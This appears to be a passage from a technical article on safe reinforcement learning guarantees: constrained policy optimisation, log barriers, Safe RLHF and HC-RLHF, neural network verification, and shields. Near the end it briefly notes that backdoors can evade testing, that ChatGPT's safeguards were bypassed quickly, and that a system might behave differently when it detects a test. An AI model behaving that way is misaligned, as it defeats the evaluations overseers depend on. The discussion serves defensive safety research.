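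At the end, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. For finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates this policy's expected reward falls short of the best by at most order

√(SA)/((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

and that its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most the same order. With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and constants set to one, this is about 22,400/√T. It drops below the largest possible discounted cost after 50,000 updates and below 1 after 500 million.

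CRPO's theorem applies only to the policy that training outputs, not to the policies that failed the check along the way. The vehicle also had to run those policies to collect data, and the theorem does not limit how unsafe they were.

In the neural version, the policy is a softmax over the outputs of a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and networks of the same shape serve as critics. Only the inner weights change, and they must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. Xu and colleagues also assume that the true action values of every such policy belong to a class of infinitely wide networks built around the same starting weights, and that the visited features do not concentrate in a few directions. The two errors are then of order

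1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

up to logarithms. The second term shrinks extremely slowly with the width. With γ = 0.99 and constants set to one, it is 100,000/m^(1/8), so bringing it down to 1 would take 10⁴⁰ hidden units. For γ = 0.9 it would still take 10²⁰. Wider networks also need more updates, because the tolerance that the theorem prescribes contains a term m/((1 − γ)√T), which is small only if T is much larger than m².

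### Log barriers

A *log-barrier method* starts from a safe policy and approaches the limit from the inside. It maximises

R(θ) + η log( b − C(θ) ),

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η > 0 is small. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. Its gradient acts like a price of η/(b − C) on cost, which rises automatically as the remaining room shrinks.

In the speed example with η = 0.1, this penalty weight is 1 when the vehicle stands still and 10 at a speed of 0.9. The barrier objective is highest at a speed of about 0.95, where the weight is about 21, close to the correct value of 20. The vehicle then receives a reward of 2.90, compared with the best safe reward of 3. With η = 0.01, the barrier objective is highest at a speed of 0.995.

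The barrier alone does not keep the policy safe, because a gradient step can jump across it. At a speed of 0.9 the gradient is 1.2, and a step size of 0.1 would take the vehicle to 1.02, which exceeds the budget. The step must therefore shrink as the remaining room shrinks. If the designer knows that the cost rises by at most 0.1 per unit of speed, the room of 0.01 permits a speed increase of less than 0.1. Limiting each step to half of that keeps every speed below 1.

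Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into the algorithm LB-SGD in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that every iterate is feasible with high probability and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring practically no improvement. Their step size uses the *smoothness* of the functions, a bound on how fast the gradients change, which makes it less cautious than a rule based only on the steepest slope. The guarantee requires such bounds to be known for the reward and the cost as functions of the policy's weights, and they can be very large for a deep policy network. As *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) notes in a review of the method, safety also depends on a safe start, assumptions about the measurements, and the prescribed rules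 for step size and sampling.

The sampling rule matters because noise has more effect near the limit. Suppose the true margin below the limit is 0.005 and the learner's estimate may be off by 0.004. With η = 0.1, the estimated weight on the constraint could be anywhere between 11 and 100. Estimating the expected number of contact steps to within 0.001 takes about 90,000 drives if the standard deviation for a single drive is 0.3, and the learner needs a new estimate after every policy update.

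When the learner observes only noisy function values, not gradients, LB-SGD needs on the order of d²/ε⁷ measurements for d weights and accuracy ε. For a small network with 1,000 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹³ measurements if the constant is one. Convex problems need on the order of d²/ε⁶. Usmanova and colleagues attribute a factor of ε⁻³, which is 1,000 at ε = 0.1, to the need to stay safe under unknown constraints. LB-SGD still scales far better with d than SafeOpt and its relatives, whose sample requirement can grow exponentially with d.

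*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies the barrier to policy gradients. It shows that stationary points of the barrier objective correspond to approximately optimal policies of the CMDP, which is stronger than showing convergence to a stationary point. The main challenge remains choosing a step size that is safe and still makes progress.

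Wendl and colleagues argue that methods that keep every iterate feasible, including trust-region and barrier methods, often neglect exploration. These methods collect data from policies close to the current one. If the vehicle has learned to use the left aisle, small changes to its policy's weights may never lead it to try the right aisle, even if that aisle is better and equally safe. Such methods therefore often need assumptions about where drives begin to guarantee that they reach the best policy.

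The methods differ most in which policies their theorems cover:

| Method | What the theorem bounds | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual loop of Paternain and colleagues | value of the dual problem | no individual policy |
| Neural actor-critic of Naskar and Aggarwal | average expected cost, plus approximation errors | the average over the run |
| CPO, exact version | expected cost after each update, with large slack | every policy |
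| CRPO | expected cost of the returned policy | a random choice among policies that passed the check |
| LB-SGD | expected cost at each iterate | every policy, with high probability |

### Violations measured during training

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline on simulated robots. One task was to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area, and the other was to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the baseline used the same trust-region updates as CPO.

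CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. The primal-dual baseline usually ended with a safe policy but repeatedly over- or under-corrected during training. With a four-legged robot, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but substantially reduced its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to choose. For the four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 prevented the robot from learning to earn any reward.

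Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. CRPO brought the constraint costs below their limits much faster than a primal-dual method did and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 128 units each, so the neural theorem, which covers a single hidden layer, doesn't apply to them.

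Both papers plot averages over five or ten training runs. When the average cost is at the limit, some runs may well exceed it. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues also measured the raised cost that CPO constrained. CPO nearly kept the original cost within the limit when it constrained that cost directly, and did better when it constrained the raised cost.

SOOPER was tested against CRPO and a primal-dual method on tasks that included Safety Gym. The results do not show how the constrained optimisers rank against each other, because SOOPER also used a learned model and ran a check before each action.

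### The same loop for language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the primal-dual loop to language models, with the language model as the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high predicted scores. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harmlessness and trains a second network, the *cost model*, to score how harmful an answer is. The penalty weight on predicted harm rises while the average predicted harm exceeds a limit.

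Unsafe policies during training matter less here than on a warehouse floor, because the developer can finish training before anyone uses the model. A more serious weakness is that the constraint limits only the average score. Suppose the cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, and the limit on the average is zero. If ninety-nine answers score −0.1 and one scores 5, the average is about −0.05, so the constraint holds even though one answer is very harmful.

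The cost model can also be wrong. If it gives a dangerous answer a score of −1, that answer makes the policy look safer, and the training loop does not discourage it. Training may make such errors more common, because it favours answers with low predicted cost even when the prediction is wrong. A convergence theorem for the loop would not remove this problem, because the Lagrangian contains only the predicted cost.

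## Tests, formal verification and shields for trained policies

A designer can also check the trained policy without changing the training algorithm. Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function that a computer can evaluate at any state, so checking it requires no theory of how the network learned it. But this check cannot prevent collisions during training. A vehicle that learns on the warehouse floor therefore needs a shield, which checks actions while the vehicle drives.

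### Counting safe drives

Suppose a finished policy collides in a fraction p of its drives. The chance that n independent drives all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000 this is just under 5%, and it is smaller still for any larger p. A designer who sees 3,000 safe drives in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the policy collides in at most 0.1% of drives. In general,

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ,

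where ln(1/δ) is about 3 for δ = 0.05. Nothing in the formula depends on the network, so a policy with a billion weights needs no more test drives than a lookup table.

It takes long tests to show that failures are rare. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. A car that fails exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the confidence in that conclusion is only 63%. To reach 95%, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure.

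The designer also has to count the policies that failed the test. If 20 different policies each collide in 0.1% of drives, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 drives without a collision. A union bound over the 20 policies corrects for this but requires about 6,000 drives per policy. Retraining creates a new policy, which needs its own test.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to drives from the same distribution as the test drives. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them, in which case the million safe miles would no longer be representative of real traffic.

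### A held-out test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a similar test to language models. They start from Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes a model under a limit on the average harm that a learned cost model predicts. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It reserves some of the prompts for the test.
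2. It fine-tunes the language model on the other prompts, under a stricter limit than the real one.
3. The finished model answers the reserved prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. If an upper confidence bound on the average score is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

For m answers with average score z̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound is

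z̄ + t · s/√m,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and large m. Suppose the limit is zero, the average score is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 4. With 1,000 answers the bound is −0.14, and the model passes. With 100 answers it is 0.22, and the model fails, although its average score is the same.

Because the model adapts to its training prompts, its average score on them looks too good. The stricter limit during training compensates for this and improves the model's chance of passing, but the safety theorem doesn't depend on the stricter limit. The general scheme is the *Seldonian framework*, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) presents as a generalisation of earlier algorithms for digital marketing. The only constraint in those algorithms was that the expected return should increase with high probability.

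By the theorem, HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average score exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. The theorem assumes that prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as in later use, and that the average score is normally distributed. Normality is a reasonable assumption for large samples. A developer can avoid it by using Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a known range for the scores instead but gives a wider margin. With 1,000 answers scored between −20 and 20, the margin grows from 0.16 to 1.36.

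The theorem doesn't mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, up to a tenth of them would pass, and all of those would be unsafe. The proof also counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer may then go back to the base model, but the algorithm hasn't tested that model.

HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model. By the counting rule, the failure rate is therefore at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, just below the 10% that the theorem allows. This bound is optimistic because the researchers drew the trials' training sets by resampling the same data. All 30 models also passed the test, so the trials do not show that the test rejects unsafe models.

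Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF under five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The experiment had only one run per limit, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

The limit of zero is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns from comparisons between two answers, and its training loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, but a language model whose answers average −0.3 would then fail the test. Safe RLHF adds terms to the loss that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. The test can show that the average score is below zero, but people would have to read the answers to establish whether the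 language model is harmless.

### Bounding the output of a network

*Formal verification* uses the network's weights to prove a statement about every input in a region, whereas sampling cannot rule out a failure at an untested state.

Suppose the vehicle drives along an aisle, x is its distance in metres from the middle, and the shelves are 0.5 metres away on either side. A network with two ReLU units computes the steering correction

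u(x) = 0.5 relu(x) − 0.5 relu(−x),

and the vehicle's next offset is x − u(x). One can see that u(x) is always x/2, so every step halves the offset. A verifier has to discover such facts automatically in networks with far more units.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each unit and combines the extremes. If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, both units lie between 0 and 0.4. The next offset is then at most 0.4 − 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is beyond the shelf. This bound is valid but too pessimistic, because it assumes that the first unit outputs 0 when x = 0.4, when it actually outputs 0.4. The bound grows by half with each step. After ten steps it is 23 metres, while the true offset is at most 0.4 millimetres.

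A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. Between −0.4 and 0.4,

relu(x) ≥ x and relu(−x) ≤ 0.2 − 0.5x.

Substituting both lines shows that the next offset is at most 0.25x + 0.1, which is never more than 0.2 on this interval. By symmetry it is never less than −0.2. The vehicle therefore cannot touch a shelf in the next step from any of these starting points.

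In this example the bound is exact, but in larger networks the lines leave gaps that widen from layer to layer. The verifier can then split the problem into cases by whether a unit is on or off. In the example, when x is positive, the second unit is zero and the first equals x, so the network is linear and no gap remains. But the number of cases can double with every undecided unit. With 100 such units there can be about 10³⁰ cases, so practical verifiers split only where it helps most and stop when they reach a limit. If the bound still overlaps the shelf at that point, the policy may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose.

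### Controllers with a verified horizon

Policies from ordinary training are often difficult to verify even when they rarely fail. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) therefore includes the verifier in training. Its method, VSRL, is designed to produce policies that provably keep the system safe for K steps from every state in a given starting region. The dynamics must be deterministic and given by a known ReLU network. The policy and dynamics can then be chained K times into one deep network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds that network's output using linear bounds and splitting the problem into smaller cases.

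VSRL adds a penalty to the usual training loss when the verifier's bounds overlap an unsafe region. If a shelf occupies positions from 0.5 to 0.7 and the verifier's bounds on the vehicle's position are 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04. The penalty is zero once the ranges no longer overlap. Because it depends on the verifier's bounds rather than the true position, gradient descent also makes the policy easier to verify.

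VSRL first trains the policy to be safe for one step, then gradually extends the horizon. It stores the starting regions that came close to violating a limit at earlier steps and continues to train on them, since a policy that learns to be safe at step 20 might otherwise become unsafe at step 5. To save time and memory, it also uses the bounds for one step as the starting region for a later one. This reduced the time for 20 training epochs from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds on one region of a lane-following task with a horizon of 20 steps.

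A single policy may still not be verifiably safe from every starting state. VSRL groups the remaining starting states by the obstacle the system might hit or the limit it might exceed, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the policy for each group. In the hardest task, flying a quadrotor in three dimensions, a single policy was verifiably safe from only 74.7% of the starting region, while several policies together covered all of it.

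Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with six other safe reinforcement learning methods:

| Task | State variables | Units per hidden layer of the dynamics network | Steps verified, VSRL | Steps verified, best other method | Reward, VSRL | Highest reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
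| Quadrotor in 2D, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

All the dynamics networks had two hidden layers. Obtaining the proof meant much lower reward in lane following, but the differences were small in most other tasks.

Each step of the quadrotor tasks lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. The full runs last 500 steps, or 10 seconds, and the evidence for safety during the rest of each run comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues tried 10 million starting points in every task, and none led to a violation within 500 steps. By the counting rule, at most about three starting points in ten million are unsafe, with 95% confidence, provided that later runs start from the same distribution.

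The proof also applies only to the dynamics network, which approximates the system's equations of motion, and does not account for the network's error. If deviations grow by 10% per step and the network's prediction is wrong by one millimetre at each step, the real position can differ from the predicted one by 1.16 metres after 50 steps. A designer who knows a limit on the error can widen the bounds by that amount at every step, but wider bounds are more likely to overlap an obstacle, which shortens the verifiable horizon.

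### Sets that the vehicle never leaves

A proof that covers 50 steps does not rule out a collision at step 51. In the aisle example, however, a proof for one step is enough for a drive of any length. Every offset within ±0.4 metres leads to one within ±0.2 metres, so the same argument applies to the next step. A set is *forward invariant* if every step that starts in it also ends in it.

A *barrier function* describes such a set by a formula. Here it can be h(x) = 0.4 − |x|, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The designer has to prove that h is never negative after a step from inside the set. This condition is weaker than the one Berkenkamp and colleagues place on their Lyapunov function, which has to decrease at every step so that the system also approaches its goal.

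An invariant set can also tolerate some model error. The predicted offset stays within 0.2 metres and the set extends to 0.4, so the proof remains valid if the real vehicle deviates from the model by up to 0.2 metres in each step. The errors don't accumulate, because the proof allows each step to start anywhere in the set.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their finite horizons give a clearly weaker guarantee, but they chose them because methods based on invariance have proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics. Those methods require a set of states that is small enough to avoid all the obstacles and large enough to contain every state the system can reach next. For a quadrotor flying between five obstacles at varying speeds, such a set can have a complicated shape in 12 dimensions.

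### A network that is affine near the limit

The designer can restrict the network where safety is at stake instead of verifying an arbitrary one. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) places a *buffer region* directly in front of the safety limit and forces the policy to be affine there, so each output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The policy can be nonlinear elsewhere.

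A ReLU network is piecewise affine, with a new piece wherever a unit switches on or off. To obtain a single piece, the method uses POLICE, an earlier training technique that makes a network affine throughout a region the designer chooses. This works because a network is affine on a polytope if each unit has the same on or off state at all of the polytope's corners.

An affine function reaches its highest and lowest values on such a region at corners, so checking a few corners is enough to bound it at infinitely many states. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and the buffer is a rectangle that extends 0.1 metres further out. Under the trained policy, the vehicle moves away from the wall at 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 metres per second at the four corners. If this speed were an exactly affine function of the state, the vehicle would move away at 0.05 metres per second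 or faster everywhere in the buffer, and could never cross it.

Real motion is not exactly affine. If the speed of approach differs from some affine function by at most ε = 0.02 metres per second, that function is at most −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03 at the corners and therefore throughout the buffer. The real speed of approach is then at most −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01, so the vehicle still moves away. In general, a speed of −2ε or lower at every corner is enough to keep the vehicle from getting closer while it is in the buffer. If the vehicle acts only at fixed intervals, the buffer must also be wider than the distance it can cover in one interval, or the vehicle could cross the buffer between actions.

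In Bouvier and colleagues' method, the learner can treat a deterministic environment as a black box and estimate the nonlinearity numerically, so it doesn't need the equations of motion and the designer doesn't have to build a model. But, as with calibration, the estimate of ε can be too small if the samples miss, for example, a slippery patch of floor.

The method also requires the action to affect the constrained quantity directly. It can enforce a position limit if the action sets the vehicle's velocity, but not if it sets the acceleration, because momentum may then carry the vehicle across the buffer whatever the policy does. The warehouse vehicle's policy controls a motor and a brake, so the method could enforce a speed limit but not a minimum distance from a shelf. Many methods based on barrier functions have the same restriction.

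The guarantee holds only once training has found a policy that satisfies the conditions. Bouvier and colleagues show that checking whether such a policy exists reduces to a tractable linear problem. In simulations of a seven-joint robot arm, they report better constraint satisfaction and higher reward than any baseline. The number of corners may limit the method in larger systems, since a box has 4,096 corners in 12 dimensions and about a trillion in 40.

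### When a shield takes over

A shield checks the trained policy's actions while the vehicle is driving, without changing the policy. It needs a *backup policy*, a set of states where that policy keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely, and a prediction of what happens after the next action. The shield allows a proposed action if the vehicle can take it and then return to the safe set under the backup policy; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

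Suppose the vehicle moves at 1 metre per second, half a metre from a shelf, and its driving policy selects an action ten times per second. The backup policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the safe set consists of states in which the vehicle stands still. The driving policy first selects acceleration to 1.1 metres per second. The vehicle would cover about 0.105 metres during this step and 0.303 metres while braking, for a total of 0.408 metres, so the shield allows the action. The driving policy then selects acceleration to 1.2 metres per second. This would take 0.115 metres, plus 0.36 metres for braking, but only 0.395 metres remain. The shield therefore brakes now, and the vehicle stops after about 0.30 metres.

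The driving policy can be any network, as with SOOPER. But this shield checks whether each predicted state is safe, while SOOPER compares an expected cost with a budget.

### A shield with a learned model

The shield in the braking example had an exact model of the vehicle's motion. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead learn a Gaussian-process model from data in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their shield predicts one step with the proposed action, followed by N steps with the backup policy. For each step, it calculates an ellipsoid of plausible states from the model's error bands. It allows the action if all ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the backup policy's invariant set.

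The calculation is simple because the backup policy is linear. The neural policy chooses only the first action, in a state that the shield knows apart from sensor noise. In all later steps, the uncertainty passes through a linear formula instead of the network.

By the safety theorem, if the check at each step t is wrong with probability at most ε_t, the probability of leaving the safe region during a run is at most the sum of all ε_t. With ε_t = 0.0001 at every step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98%, and a run of 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. For runs without a fixed end, ε_t can shrink over time so that the sum stays finite.

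The bound has three main conditions:

- The designer supplies the linear backup policy and an invariant set for it, and every run starts inside that set.
- The dynamics change at a bounded rate, and the Gaussian-process model is calibrated with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution closely enough.

The last condition matters because the shield relies on very small probabilities. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.72 standard deviations with probability 0.0001. For a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is roughly 25 times as high. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the distributions were broadly Gaussian in most of their environments, but this does not establish that they would be in others.

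The published rule for the size of the ellipsoids also seems too lenient. It uses the value of 3.72 for a tolerance of 0.0001, which is correct for one straight boundary at one moment. A recovery of 100 steps has 100 opportunities to fail. To cover them all with a union bound, the shield would need a tolerance of 0.000001 for each, or 4.75 standard deviations, and more if there are several boundaries. The correction is affordable, because the calculation takes equally long for any tolerance. Earlier shields for random dynamics simulated many possible outcomes instead. By the counting rule, they need about 46,000 safe simulations per check to establish a tolerance of 0.0001 with 99% confidence. (Goodall and Belardinelli state a tolerance of 0.00001 for most of their experiments, but their safety bounds and the figure of 46,000 match 0.0001.)

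They tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 100% in every task. Two constrained optimisers without a shield often earned more reward but were less safe. In one obstacle course, a primal-dual method earned a reward of 34.2 but was never safe, while the shielded agent earned 22.9. Two earlier shields were also 100% safe, but they had access to the exact dynamics and ran without noise. The new shield matched or exceeded their reward in most tasks.

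Early in training, the shielded agent violated the constraints because the model was not yet calibrated. The theorem applies only once the model is calibrated, and the designer has to judge from the data when it is. The method therefore provides safety from the first action only if the designer begins with a calibrated model. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because some of the final policies were unsafe when the researchers ran them without it.

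The most complex task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The robot never fell and earned the full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened in all 1,000 steps, so the backup policy, not the neural policy, controlled it throughout. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the quality of the backup policy and the size of its invariant set are critical, and that finding large enough sets for complex robots remains an open problem.

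### The case for a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems in general should come with proofs of this kind. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The method of Wu and colleagues already has this form, with the dynamics network as the world model, the obstacles and angle limits as the specification, and α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

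The main argument is that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may overlook a serious failure, and someone may have planted a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues note that experts examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. A proof that holds for every input would cover the inputs that the system uses to tell a test from real use.

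They compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The objection is that a proof about a model doesn't establish anything about the world until someone has validated the model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects that matter for the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. This requirement is hard to check. A proof can be flawless even if its quadrotor model omits wind or its warehouse model omits glass doors. If 1% of real drives involve something that the model omits, the proof doesn't apply to those drives. To show with 95% confidence that such surprises occur in at most 0.1% of drives, the designer again needs 3,000 drives without one. Validating the model this way requires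 assuming that test conditions resemble later use, an assumption that proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Still, a designer who tests a model instead of a policy can reuse the model for many policies. Retraining then doesn't require new test drives, as long as the new policy stays in conditions where the model has proved accurate. The model can also be deliberately imprecise. In the aisle example, the designer only has to establish that the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres, which is much easier than predicting every movement exactly. For mechanical systems, physics provides much of the evidence that a model is accurate enough.

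A shield can add a second layer of protection. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². If a policy would collide in 0.1% of drives and a shield misses 0.1% of those cases, there would be one collision in a million drives. But if both rely on a camera that cannot detect glass, both will fail at a glass door.

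For a language model, the world model would have to predict what people do with an answer, and nobody has an equivalent of the laws of motion for that. The specification would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are difficult to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. HC-RLHF uses a learned cost model in place of both the world model and the specification.
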